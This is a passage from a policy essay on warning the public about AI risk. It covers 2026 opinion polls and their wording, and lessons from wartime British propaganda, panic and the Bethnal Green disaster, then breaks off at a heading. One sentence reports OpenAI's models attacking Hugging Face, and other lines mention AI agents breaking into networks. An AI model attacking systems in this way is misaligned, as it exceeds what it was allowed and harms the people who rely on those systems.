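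People in much of the world are more positive about AI than Americans are. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Fear for the future tended to be greater in wealthy countries where many people use AI every day (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* also ranks Americans among the most pessimistic about AI.

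The evidence for Britain is less clear. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of opinion research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the evidence on overall sentiment mixed, though people in both Britain and the United States may be more concerned than optimistic. British officials should not assume that American percentages apply to Britain.

### How the question changes the answer

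Poll results change a lot when people are offered a middle answer. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, without offering a middle answer. Gallup's survey with Bentley University asks a similar question but offers one. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly four in ten people in the Gallup survey say that AI does more harm than good. Very few say that it does more good. The table adds three more questions, from Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), Ipsos, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*.

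| Poll of US adults | Choice | Negative | In between or no opinion | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | More harm or more good in daily life | 53% | 13% | 34% |
| Bentley-Gallup, May 2026 | More harm or more good | Nearly 40% | About half | 9% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Ipsos | Effect on society today | 35% | More than half | 10% |
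| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | Effect on the country over ten years | 42% | 41% | 17% |

Someone could use real polls to show either that Americans are alarmed, by quoting the 53%, or that they are undecided, by quoting Gallup.

Polls about AI should also let people say they are unsure, because these people are an important audience for a government that wants to explain something, and a poll without that option can't identify them. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% chose "too quickly", almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September. But Pew offered "not sure", and 16% chose it. Only 19% thought the pace was about right, compared with 27% in the AP-NORC poll. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that up to about a fifth of people choose "not sure"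 on some AI questions. She also avoids technical terms such as "algorithmic bias".

Some poll questions force people to choose between two things they want. In a Fox News poll of voters in December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development of AI, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that when AP-NORC asked about each goal separately, nearly half of adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to compete with China on AI. Many people evidently want both caution and a lead over China.

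Other questions don't mention what people would have to give up. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12% if it added $50. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Few people can picture what they would lose from slower development, so support might well be lower if the question named a specific loss.

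The question about human survival needs the most care. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand and someone who expects disaster within ten years could both reasonably be somewhat concerned. News reports remove more of the uncertainty. On 16 September The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) said that about two-thirds of respondents warned of a moderate risk. On the same day Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described what was apparently the same poll, but its headline reported fear rather than a perceived risk.

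### What polls leave out

Associated Press reporters interviewed people as well as reporting AP-NORC's percentages. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told them that his main worry about AI was losing his job. He could picture self-driving trucks going up and down Interstate 35 day and night. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, was frustrated that the president would not regulate AI companies. Both could truthfully tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast, but a leaflet about AI agents breaking into computer networks would address neither concern. Mass Observation's method, with a better sample of people, would show how common each worry is and what words people use for it.

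National averages can also hide growing divisions between groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. YouGov's respondents sign themselves up, so the results call for some caution, but a gap that grew from 3 points to 17 is hard to dismiss. An official who looked only at the national figure would notice the rising worry but miss that the risk of extinction was becoming a party issue. A warning from a politician of either party would now sound partisan to many people.

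Polls mostly record what people say, and what they do with AI is as hard to interpret as the gas masks were. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that chatbot use had grown substantially since 2024, and that about one adult in four used chatbots every day. More people still expected AI to harm them than to help them. Daily users might not really believe the danger, might have employers who expect them to use AI, or might see no connection between a chatbot that drafts letters and a catastrophe. Pew also changed its question about chatbot use in 2026, so some of the reported growth may come from the new wording.

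### Measuring before and after a warning

To find out whether a warning changed anything, a government has to ask the same question, with the same possible answers, before and after. AP-NORC's 64% and Pew's 63% do not show that the alarming news of the summer and September had no effect, because the two polls offered different answers. Even small changes to a question matter. In early May 2026, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later YouGov (2026) asked a similar question, and only Democrats reached 71%, so the national figure must have been lower. Few people are likely to have calmed down in three weeks, so the drop probably came from the change in the question.

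Quinnipiac asked the same question twice in 2026, and 55% of Americans in March and 53% in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Between the two polls, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and Coxon and Amodei gave their warnings. Either these events didn't change people's general view of AI, or a question about daily life cannot measure fear of a catastrophe. In Pew's surveys, the share who are more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since, though the latest, in June, came before the summer's incidents.

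Poll results can also change by chance. The AP-NORC poll had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The difference between two such polls has a larger margin, about 4.1 points (2.9 multiplied by the square root of two), because both contain error. A rise from 64% to 67% after a government warning could easily be due to who happened to respond.

Even a larger change in people's answers might come from the news rather than the government's message. The MOI had no way to separate the two, but a government today could send a warning to some randomly chosen areas a week before the others and ask people in both the same questions before the rest receive it. The method would not suit an emergency, but a week's delay would do little harm for a leaflet about a danger that may be years away. Some people in the later areas would see the warning online, which would make its effect look smaller than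 it was.

Besides asking about worry, a survey could find out whether people saw the warning, what they think they were asked to do, and whether they have done it. Home Intelligence preferred hard figures such as recruitment totals where it could get them, but knew these could mislead too. A fall in recruits might mean that a campaign had failed, or that everyone willing to join had already done so. If a government asked companies to report dangerous behaviour by their AI systems and the reports then stopped, it would have to find out whether the systems had improved or the companies were no longer looking.

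## Judging whether a warning will cause panic

Surveys can show how worried people are about AI today, but not what they would do if the government told them a catastrophe was likely. British officials faced the same problem in the 1930s, when they predicted that bombing would cause mass flight and mental breakdown. Because they wrote their predictions down, historians have been able to compare them with what happened.

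### The forecast and the outcome

In *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of his history of wartime social policy, the official historian Richard Titmuss traced the forecast of deaths to a single multiplication. In 1924 the Air Staff settled on 50 casualties for every ton of bombs, based on the raids of 1917 and 1918. As estimates of German air power grew, officials multiplied each new tonnage by 50. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the 50 came from. That year, while considering what compensation the state might have to pay, the Committee of Imperial Defence assumed 60 days of bombing that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. The Home Office expected mass burials, because coffins would have needed 20 million square feet of timber a month.

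Bombing killed 60,595 civilians in Britain over more than five years, about a tenth of the number forecast. In a later chapter, *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss compared other forecasts with what happened.

| | Before the war | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 600,000 in 60 days | 60,595 in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton of bombs | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities |
| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in a fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
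| Psychiatric casualties | Up to three for every physical casualty | No rise in patients at hospitals and clinics |
| Homelessness | Largely overlooked | About 2.25 million people by June 1941 |

Titmuss thought that the authorities had been so focused on the prospect of panicking crowds that they overlooked the ordinary problem of keeping families housed. The bombs drove 35 people out of their homes for every civilian they killed, which surprised the authorities.

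Before the war, the authorities prepared for mass panic. In 1931 the first evacuation committee saw its task as preventing "a disorderly general flight" from London. From December 1937 the Commissioner of Police was asking for about 17,000 regular troops, on top of 20,000 reserve constables, to control the exodus and prevent panic at the stations. The army disliked the idea of keeping order among nervous civilians. Titmuss read thousands of official papers from the period and found almost no sign that the fear of collapse rested on anything but instinct.

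### Where the fear of crowds came from

A respectable theory supported the instinct. The French writer Gustave Le Bon argued in the 1890s that people absorbed into a mixed crowd become impulsive and lose their judgement. Wilfred Trotter, a London professor of surgery, applied similar ideas to war in a best-selling book. As Jones summarises it, Trotter believed that a herd instinct draws people together in a crisis, but that this would not protect them in a total war. He thought civilians lacked the discipline and formal bonds of soldiers, and that prolonged danger would turn them into an "undisciplined civil mob". As a remedy, he suggested finding civilians something to do and reducing the segregation of social classes.

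Recent history seemed to support him. Mackay (2003), in *Civilian morale in Britain during the Second World War*, points out that Russia's home front had collapsed in 1917 and Central Europe's a year later, after which every government took civilian morale seriously. Between 100,000 and 300,000 people had also sheltered in Underground stations during air raids on London, which the Committee of Imperial Defence read as a lack of resolve.

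That reading was a mistake that is easy to repeat. People who go underground during an air raid are taking a sensible precaution. Better evidence was hard to find because the government had censored reports of the raids. *When war came home*, a study of air-raid shock in the First World War, describes newspapers that dutifully portrayed the British as cheerful and plucky. More accounts of nervous illness appeared after the war. The planners of the 1930s were therefore working from press reports that understated people's distress and a theory that was too pessimistic.

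### How people behaved under the bombs

*Civilian Morale During the Second World War* (Jones, Woolven, Durodié and Wessely, 2004) reviewed wartime assessments and medical literature and found little evidence that admissions for mental illness had risen appreciably. *Public Panic and Morale* (Jones, Woolven and colleagues, 2006) drew on restricted government investigations and intelligence reports about the major bombed towns, and concluded that panic was rare and arose only in specific circumstances. More generally, morale depended on the intensity of the raids, how prepared people were, and how well they thought the war was going. Both studies attribute people's resilience partly to Trotter's remedy, since large numbers of them had a part in their own defence.

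Trekking was the behaviour that most resembled the forecast. In the spring of 1941 thousands of people left Plymouth, Hull and Merseyside every evening to sleep in the countryside, some of them in barns. This alarmed officials, but it was a reasonable way for frightened people to get some sleep. The Ministry of Home Security investigated, and Titmuss reports the result in *Argument of Strain*, his chapter on mental health. Excluding workers whose houses had been badly damaged, trekkers lost no more time from work than people who slept at home. The Chief Constable of Lancashire saw nothing resembling panic among the people leaving Liverpool, who were cheerful but determined to spend the night somewhere else.

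Many people took too few precautions, although the government had worried before the war that deep shelters would breed "timorous troglodytes". At the peak, in the autumn of 1940, only about one Londoner in seven spent the night in a public shelter or Underground station. A survey of several South London boroughs that December found that about half the people with a shelter close by did not use it, although they had plenty of time to get there. The ministry estimated that if they had, half as many of the people exposed to 250 kg bombs would have been killed or seriously injured.

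About 1.4 million people left Greater London in expectation of bombing between the middle of 1939 and the end of that September, compared with about 900,000 in the year that included the Blitz. A warning can evidently prompt a great many people to leave, but these departures were mostly orderly, and many were part of the government's own evacuation scheme.

Someone who fears panic after an AI catastrophe could fairly object that this record doesn't settle the matter, because Britain never had a catastrophe on that scale. Titmuss allowed that officials' fears might not have been refuted so emphatically if the attack had come as early and as heavily as they expected. Jones and colleagues make a similar point, noting that most civilians could expect to survive. The bombs killed 0.3% of London's population, and no more than 0.5% even in Plymouth and Coventry.

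In *Panic*, the American sociologist Clarke (2002) cites the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which studied German and Japanese cities devastated by firestorms and atomic bombs. The survey recorded terror and anguish but little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm, which was a reasonable response to the danger.

### The dispute over the Blitz spirit

Several historians think the story of calm civilians is exaggerated. Angus Calder found "widespread fear and paranoia bordering on panic" in the Britain of 1940. Clive Ponting thought the Blitz spirit owed more to propaganda and a censored press than to reality.

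In April 1941, while the bombs were still falling, Tom Harrisson of Mass Observation dissented in a letter to the *British Medical Journal*, saying that doctors had missed an epidemic. He said people who broke down after a raid went to bed and stayed there, too ashamed to see their doctor. Croft (2016) quotes his complaint of a tendency to "gloss over the serious psychological effects" of raids. Some psychiatrists denied this. But a colleague of theirs at Guy's Hospital was seeing more patients with symptoms that medicine could not explain, and a doctor near Bristol reported more indigestion and at least 15% of people absent from work after severe bombing. Researchers also found that perforated ulcers became more common when more bombs fell.

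In the best-known study on the other side, the psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis examined records from family doctors and hospitals and found no significant increase in mental illness. But his report was meant to convince the American government that Britain had not lost its nerve. In *War on fear*, Burney (2012) sorts historians' explanations into three groups: people did not panic, they panicked and the authorities ignored it, or they suffered in less spectacular ways.

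The last of these looks strongest. Censorship could keep panic out of the newspapers, but it did not apply to the secret reports that Jones and colleagues used, and the people who wrote such reports were more inclined to exaggerate trouble than to hide it. Mackay also rejects the revisionist case, while accepting that some panic and defeatism occurred. Harrisson's claim is harder to dismiss, and Jones and colleagues leave open whether stress-related stomach and heart complaints increased. However, such complaints are not panic and would not have required 17,000 soldiers. The revisionists weaken the legend of the Blitz, but they do not show that the forecast was right. Their work does remind officials today that frightening people can do harm even when nobody panics.

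### The crush at Bethnal Green

Bethnal Green is the British case people most readily cite as a wartime panic. On 3 March 1943, 173 people died on the stairs of an unfinished Underground station in east London used as a shelter. No bombs fell on the borough that night.

Laurence Dunne, the magistrate who led a private inquiry, heard 80 witnesses within days. He blamed a sudden surge towards the entrance by 350 to 400 people alarmed by a salvo of anti-aircraft rockets. But he wrote of the crowd left outside that "panic is not perhaps the right word", according to extracts in The National Archives' *Bethnal Green Tube Shelter Inquiry Report*. The coroner's jury heard nothing to suggest a stampede. In July 1944 a High Court judge went further, finding that someone had slipped on unsafe steps before the guns fired and that there had been no rush. Nobody was on duty to stop the people behind,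 so they kept walking in.

Moore (2024), in *The Bethnal Green Shelter Disaster*, agrees with the judge. He calculates that the stairs would have filled within about ten seconds of the fall, and thinks the frantic people outside were looking for relatives after the deaths had happened. Dunne's witnesses had fresher memories than the judge's, so we cannot rule out the surge Dunne described. But Dunne also found that the shelter had a single entrance, dim lighting and no crush barrier, and he called the missing barrier the main structural defect. People who hurry towards a shelter when they expect a raid are not behaving irrationally, and a better entrance might have saved many of those who died.

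The government's handling of the disaster shows how a belief in panic can affect what officials tell the public. The first official statement left out the location and emphasised that there had been no panic (The National Archives, *Bringing the Bethnal Green disaster to light*). The Home Secretary, Herbert Morrison, promised to publish the inquiry's conclusions, subject to security (Hansard, 1943). Dunne's report then described a crowd that had lost control of itself.

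Morrison warned the War Cabinet that if the conclusions stayed secret, people would assume "there was something to hide", according to minutes in The National Archives' *Bethnal Green Tube Shelter disaster*. His colleagues thought that publication would give the incident too much importance and might encourage more nuisance raids. In April he told the Commons that the accident was due to "a fortuitous combination of circumstances" (Hansard). The report came out in January 1945. Morrison explained that he had considered publishing only the criticisms of officials, but that this would have distorted the report (Hansard, 1945).

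Ministers had therefore told the public there was no panic while privately believing there had been some, and the public version was probably nearer the truth. Moore rejects the accusation of a cover-up because newspapers had printed most of the facts within days. But *Bethnal Green Tube Shelter Disaster an Oral History* reports that some of those involved were told not to talk about the disaster. Claims of a cover-up have persisted into this century, much as Morrison predicted.

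The government's best reason for secrecy was that other shelters also had narrow entrances, which the enemy might have exploited before builders could alter them. That was a good argument for keeping some details secret until the work was done, but it did not justify almost two years of secrecy.

### Panic in later disasters

Sociologists have studied disasters systematically since the war. E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center in the United States, told Clarke that he could hardly name more than a few marginal cases of panic in nearly 700 field studies. Clarke concedes that football crowds occasionally stampede, and that the true rate of panic is unknown because nobody has surveyed all disasters.

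People often use the word "panic" to describe fear. One survivor of a 1999 plane crash in Arkansas said that "panic set in", then described how he and several other men had pulled open a hole in the fuselage and let six to eight people out ahead of him. During a 1977 fire that killed 165 people at a Kentucky supper club, customers queued calmly at the side exits, though some screamed and pushed once the smoke reached them. Clarke thinks more would have lived if they had felt urgency sooner.

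These studies mostly concern people who could see the danger and had somewhere to go. They provide much less evidence about how people would live for months with a warning of a danger they couldn't see. The closest British evidence comes from the months of waiting in 1939 and 1940, when people left their gas masks at home.

### Elite panic and behavioural fatigue

Officials keep expecting panic despite this record, perhaps partly because of films. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) traces a familiar plot to *Panic in the Streets*, a 1950 film in which experts race to stop a catastrophe while keeping the citizens of New Orleans in the dark. The company operating the Three Mile Island nuclear plant similarly withheld the seriousness of its 1979 accident from the public, and even from government officials, to reduce panic. Early in the Covid pandemic, New York mayor Bill de Blasio urged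 people to go about their lives, and he later said he had been trying to avoid panic.

In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Clarke and Chess propose that people in power may fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. Their examples include the anthrax attacks of 2001. They call their argument "evocative, not definitive", which is about right. "Elite panic" is a memorable label, and a critic can easily attach it to any cautious decision. Still, pre-war Britain offers an example of fear among leaders. Churchill, quoted in *The Expected Consequences*, recalled that any minister who thought of quarrelling with Hitler had to picture "frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter" in the capital. The government kept the conclusions of its casualty forecast to itself, so the forecast never frightened the public into flight, but it may well have affected how ministers dealt with Germany.

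In 2020, the British government had a related worry that if it imposed a lockdown too early, "behavioural fatigue" would set in and people would stop complying. According to *The UK COVID-19 Response* (Sibony, 2020), behavioural scientists objected that this fatigue was intuitively plausible but not documented. They did not object to advice on hand-washing, which would do little harm if it turned out to be wrong, whereas delaying a lockdown could lead to deaths.

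"Behavioural fatigue" can mean two things. Harvey (2020), in *Behavioral Fatigue*, distinguishes fatigue like that of a tired muscle, where people become less able to keep up a behaviour the longer they have done it, from ordinary reasons for giving up, such as being irritated by the rules, missing friends, or thinking the danger has passed. The fall in gas-mask carrying in early 1940 seems to have had ordinary reasons, since more people carried their masks again after Dunkirk. An official who saw only the fall might have diagnosed fatigue and stopped asking people to carry masks, when they needed a reason to think the risk was still real.

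In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) described the response of Britain's governments as often "too little, too late". The inquiry estimated that delaying the first lockdown by a week led to about 23,000 deaths, according to NDTV's *UK's Covid Lockdown Delay Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths* (2025). It would be unfair to blame all those deaths on one bad theory, since Pym, the BBC's health editor, noted that the inquiry's report included other reasons for caution, such as scientific advisers not knowing how widely the virus was spreading.

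### When sensible people overwhelm a system

Despite the evidence against panic, warnings can cause harm. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it cannot repay everyone at once. A depositor who expects others to withdraw their savings has good reason to withdraw first, and if enough people do this, the bank fails. In September 2007 customers queued outside branches of Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, after learning that it needed emergency support from the Bank of England. The queues ended once the government guaranteed their savings. Telling customers to stay calm would not have removed their reason for queuing.

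Panic buying works in much the same way. Shops keep only a few days' stock of many goods, so shelves can empty when most households buy a little extra, as they did in spring 2020. An official who warns of a shortage can therefore help cause one. But forecasts of such runs can be wrong. Before the year 2000, when people feared that computers would fail at midnight, the head of the US Federal Reserve worried about a rush to withdraw cash, Clarke recalls, but none followed.

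The 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway is a harder case, because nobody can see nerve gas. About 5,500 people sought medical care after a cult released sarin on several trains, and 12 died. In a talk reported in The Psychologist, Jones said that 450 people sought care for every one who needed it, and took this as a sign of panic. That ratio roughly matches the number of patients per death, but many survivors also needed treatment, so it overstates the problem. Still, many who arrived were unharmed, and they took up the time of doctors who had dying patients. Each of them was probably right to worry, since a passenger could not tell a harmless headache from the first sign of poisoning.

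### What an official should fear from a warning about AI

An official who wants to withhold information about AI "to avoid panic" should have to explain who would do what if they learned it, and why. Some explanations will be much better than others.

Runs on banks or goods are possible, but only if a warning gives people a reason to withdraw cash or stock up. The warnings of September 2026 were about human extinction, and cash and tinned food would be little help against that. But if a government said that AI agents might disable card payments next week, withdrawing cash would be sensible. The government could reduce the danger of a run by arranging supplies of cash, and guarantees for savings where needed, before it issued the warning. Hospitals would need similar preparation if someone used AI to help make a biological weapon. Given what happened in Tokyo, officials should expect large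 numbers of unharmed people to ask for help.

The risk of helping attackers is a stronger reason to withhold information. If a government announces that an AI model has found a way into widely used software, criminals may use it before anyone can repair the software. The leak of two flaws in the programming language PHP revived this fear in October 2026. The same concern was the sound part of the argument over Bethnal Green, and it has the same limits here. It justifies withholding the technical details, but not the existence of the danger, and only until the software is repaired.

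Resignation is harder to judge. People might conclude that catastrophe is certain and stop supporting the measures that could prevent it. The wartime evidence for this is suggestive at most. Harrisson's patients who took to their beds might be examples. So might the residents of Islington and Southwark, who by April 1941 took very little notice of a siren unless they could hear something happening, but they had mostly got used to the raids, which is almost the opposite of despair. Polls about how worried people are cannot distinguish those who want action from those who have given up, so a government should also ask whether people think anything can still be done before assuming either.

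A race between states would do more damage than any reaction by the public. If one government announced that a decisive AI capability was close, a rival might speed up its own work and take less care over safety. David Sacks's argument that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up already reflects this pressure. The evidence for such a race comes from how officials and companies reason about one another, not from the disaster studies. Keeping the public uninformed would do little to prevent it, since foreign governments can read Amodei's essay too. They would learn more from an official statement only if it revealed secret information, such as a test result. The official should weigh that disclosure with the people who negotiate with other states.

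## Choosing between explanation, exhortation and law

A warning about AI can be useless even if it causes no panic and helps no attacker, because there are some results that no message can achieve. Home Intelligence argued in its paper *Home Front Propaganda* that messages have this limit, and in November 1941 it advised the Ministry of Information to run fewer campaigns and press other departments for more laws.

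### Appeals, exhortations and explanations

Besides exhortations and explanations, Home Intelligence recognised a third type of publicity, the appeal, which asks people to volunteer or to change a habit. By late 1941 it expected appeals for volunteers to fail, because keen people had already joined and everyone else assumed that the government would take them if it really needed them. In March 1941, according to the Ministry of Information's weekly report, an appeal in Manchester for people to watch business premises for fires had failed, and the city was considering compulsion. Home Intelligence made an exception for single actions, such as giving blood, that don't change a person's way of life.

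The easiest appeals to change a habit asked people to do differently something they had to do anyway, such as cooking. It was harder to persuade everyone to do what only some people did, such as growing vegetables. It was hardest to persuade people to do something nobody did, such as wearing a transparent celluloid mask during a cold, which would make the wearer conspicuous and "brand him as one who plays for safety".

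The Ministry of Food had the easiest tasks and a large budget. Up to May 1941 it spent £565,000 on press and poster campaigns, about a third of the £1,734,400 spent by all departments, excluding the National Savings campaign. Home Intelligence accepted that the food campaigns had worked, but concluded from the spending that even simple results require a lot of advertising. The ministry's success therefore does not show what a large budget could achieve with a difficult request.

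Home Intelligence liked exhortation least. The "Mightier Yet" campaign tried to make people confident of victory when they already were. Advertising had no effect on complacent people, and even unanimous press warnings about invasion had not convinced them. Home Intelligence proposed leaving exhortation to events and to Churchill. It also thought exhortation could do harm. A worker who is idle for lack of materials becomes cynical about the people in charge when a government poster tells him to work harder, so Home Intelligence would have told him why the materials were late.

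In February 1942 the Ministry of Information's reviewers raised a different doubt about urging people on. Factory output had jumped after the fall of France, then dropped as long hours and seven-day weeks wore people out, and it recovered only when managers cut the hours. The reviewers suggested that in a long war a country might do better to keep some effort in reserve. They credited the slogan "Going to it" with some results after Dunkirk, but admitted that nobody could separate its effect from that of Dunkirk itself.

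Explanation had the best record. It covered radio commentaries on the war, instructions for what to do after an air raid, and the reasons for clothes rationing. Home Intelligence did not expect explanation to replace the law, and most of its examples were explanations of existing laws.

### When to legislate instead

When war broke out, the government ordered people to black out their windows. They grumbled, and a few were prosecuted, but they complied. Eighteen months later, the government urged them to wear something white in the dark, for their own and others' safety. Home Intelligence called this campaign a complete failure and thought that an order backed by a few prosecutions would almost certainly have succeeded. It accused departments of using propaganda as "an easy way of avoiding the task of legislation".

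It then set out what the ministry should do whenever somebody proposed a campaign:

1. Decide whether the result is essential. If it is, legislate or take administrative action, and explain the measure before and after. If the government refuses to legislate, warn it that publicity will probably fail, and find out its reasons so that the public can hear them.
2. If the result is only desirable, consider dropping the campaign, on the principle of not badgering people. If the campaign goes ahead, explanation is likelier to work than an emotional appeal.
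3. Find out what stops people from doing as the government asks. A poster cannot look after a woman's children while she works, though publicity may embarrass the responsible department into opening a nursery.
4. Prepare for success. In March 1941 some householders had sorted their scrap for salvage, only to find that the dustcarts had no room for it. People who have wasted their effort once are harder to persuade the next time.
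5. Measure the result against the target.

Home Intelligence also warned the government against contradicting its messages through its actions. For example, the government had asked people not to travel on bank holidays and then run extra trains for them.

A law could fail too. Home Intelligence thought that people would accept compulsion if the government made the reasons absolutely clear, demanded equal sacrifice from everyone, explained in detail what each person had to do, and adjusted the rules afterwards for hard cases. Home Intelligence expected trouble from any order in the spirit of "Do this because I say so".

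### Recruiting women for the army

While Home Intelligence was writing, the government was using advertising to recruit women into the Auxiliary Territorial Service (ATS), the women's branch of the army. In July, a minister told the Commons that there was no present intention to conscript women (Hansard, 1941). Home Intelligence cited the campaign as the latest attempt to use publicity in place of a law.

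Home Intelligence's *Summary of a Report by Mass Observation on the A.T.S. Campaign* describes the reactions of 600 women, mainly in London and Coventry. More than nine in ten had seen the advertising, about six in ten had read some of it, and four in ten could recall a particular item. Roughly a third said they ought to join, but only one had torn out the coupon. The best-remembered poster, Abram Games's head of an ATS girl, drew fourteen favourable comments for every critical one, so the artwork was not the reason for the weak response.

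The Wartime Social Survey's interviews, reported in Home Intelligence's *Public Opinion and the A.T.S*, help explain the lone coupon. Among 1,031 potential recruits, the unwilling mostly objected to leaving home or had dependants to look after. Many disliked the ATS uniform or had heard bad things about the service. Only 24% of potential recruits said they would resent compulsion. Of 611 women already serving, 4% gave advertisements as their reason for joining, though Home Intelligence pointed out that good advertising can influence people without their noticing. It ended with the commercial maxim "when advertising won't sell a product, look at the product".

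Mass Observation agreed about the obstacles but had more faith in persuasion. It thought a campaign could succeed if the army improved the uniform and let women serve near their families, and if the government stated the facts "much more roughly and firmly". Nobody found out whether it was right, because the government introduced conscription for single women in their twenties before the year ended.

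In February 1942 Home Intelligence reported that people accepted the call-up as desirable and essential, but it was judging its own prediction, and other evidence is more mixed. In a wartime survey on MOI Digital, an online archive of the ministry's papers, 97% of women thought it necessary for women to go into war work, but three-quarters hoped for an exemption themselves, according to the survey's conclusions. Volunteering had also not failed as badly as Home Intelligence implied. The National Archives puts the number of women in the three auxiliary services at over 213,000 by January 1942, too early for conscription to have supplied many of them. By June 1944 there were over 450,000.

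### How far to trust the advice

Home Intelligence called its conclusions "extremely tentative" because few campaigns had been properly studied, yet it declared that exhortations which conflict with common sense will always fail. It also belonged to the ministry that made the posters, and its theory shifted the blame for failed campaigns to departments that would not legislate. But an organisation protecting its own interests would hardly have recommended that the ministry do less of its main work.

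The blackout is the best example in favour of law, but it needs qualifying. The historians Irving and Wiggam found that the authorities had prosecuted 925,000 people for lighting offences by the end of the war, or about one for every sixteen of the country's 15 million households. People did accept the blackout, but arguments about civil liberties died down largely because the bombing began, so events helped the law as they sometimes helped posters. The blackout was also easy to enforce, because a warden could see a lit window from the street and knew whose it was. In *The real lessons of the Blitz for Covid-19*, Irving, Cresswell and colleagues conclude from the blackout that governments need to explain how people's behaviour serves the national interest, as well as use sanctions.

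Home Intelligence also wrote that the public had welcomed compulsory fire-watching. In January 1942, the Home Secretary, Herbert Morrison, told the Commons that about 60% of those registered in England and Wales had claimed exemption (Hansard, 1942). Most of them said they were already doing such work, so the figure is weaker evidence of reluctance than it looks. But it does suggest that meeting the condition about hard cases required a lot of administration. By the end of April 1943, tribunals had excused 61,272 women from fire-guard duty for exceptional hardship (Hansard, 1943).

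The gas-mask campaign of 1941 is the hardest case for the advice, because legislation was not a simple alternative. People were waiting for an order, but in August 1940 Sir John Anderson had declined to make it an offence to go without a mask, saying he preferred to rely on the public's good sense (Hansard, 1940). In April 1941 another minister said that such an order would be very difficult to enforce (Hansard, 1941). It might also have misled people. The Ministry of Information had predicted in its weekly report that March that the public would take an order as a sign that gas was imminent, and might stop believing in the danger if no gas came.

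So the government was asking people to do something that they thought unnecessary and that it would not compel. Home Intelligence suggested that during the lull in the raids the government could reasonably make a smaller request, that people have their masks inspected. The government kept asking people to carry their masks, with little effect. In the spring of 1942, interviewers for Wartime Social Survey's *Public Attitudes to Government Instructions* (1942) asked 2,034 people to name anything the government was asking people to do. Salvage was the most common answer, at 31%, while 4.9% mentioned gas masks and 27.6% could name nothing.

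### Coughs and sneezes

Home Intelligence claimed that a fine of forty shillings did more to stop spitting than £20,000 of advertising did to stop careless coughing and sneezing. It also imagined a law against sneezing without a handkerchief, with propaganda to explain it. A government would struggle to enforce such a law because sneezing, unlike spitting, is rarely voluntary.

The Ministry of Health had launched a campaign on the subject in October 1941, with the slogan "Coughs and Sneezes Spread Diseases", so Home Intelligence was writing before anyone had measured its results. The following summer the Wartime Social Survey interviewed 1,795 people picked at random from ration-book records in towns across England and South Wales. About two-thirds were women.

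When interviewers read the slogans aloud, 79% of people said they remembered at least one. More usefully, they also asked how people could avoid spreading infection when they coughed or sneezed. According to the summary on MOI Digital, 28% of those who remembered a slogan mentioned using a handkerchief, compared with 15% of those who did not. Asked how colds spread, 54% of those who remembered a slogan blamed other people's coughs and sneezes, compared with 38% of the others. The investigators credited the campaign with these differences.

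The investigators may have been partly right, but people who notice health posters probably know more about health to begin with. When asked how to avoid infection, those who remembered the slogans also gave more of the other answers, which suggests that they simply had more to say. When asked how colds spread, the two groups gave other answers about equally often, which fits the investigators' view better.

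If the campaign caused the whole gap in answers about handkerchiefs, it taught the answer to 13% of the 79% who remembered it, or about ten people in every hundred. After a winter of posters, films and radio talks, only 26% of the whole sample gave the answer the campaign was designed to teach. Nobody knows how many of them used a handkerchief, because the Survey recorded only what people said.

Publicity continued, and a later survey found wider awareness of the message. MOI Digital's *Summary of Information about Three Ministry of Health Campaigns* reports that roughly half the people questioned remembered that the publicity was about sneezing into a handkerchief. Remembering what a poster was about is easier than giving the advice unprompted, so the two surveys do not prove that knowledge had doubled. The posters were cheap. Hansard gives £12,600 as the cost of more than 150,000 posters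 and vehicle bills in the campaign that began in October 1942.

Home Intelligence was therefore too harsh in calling half-measures a waste of money. If a modest campaign persuades one person in ten to cover their sneezes, some people will avoid catching a cold. But the same response to an instruction that everyone had to follow would be a disaster.

### What a message about AI is for

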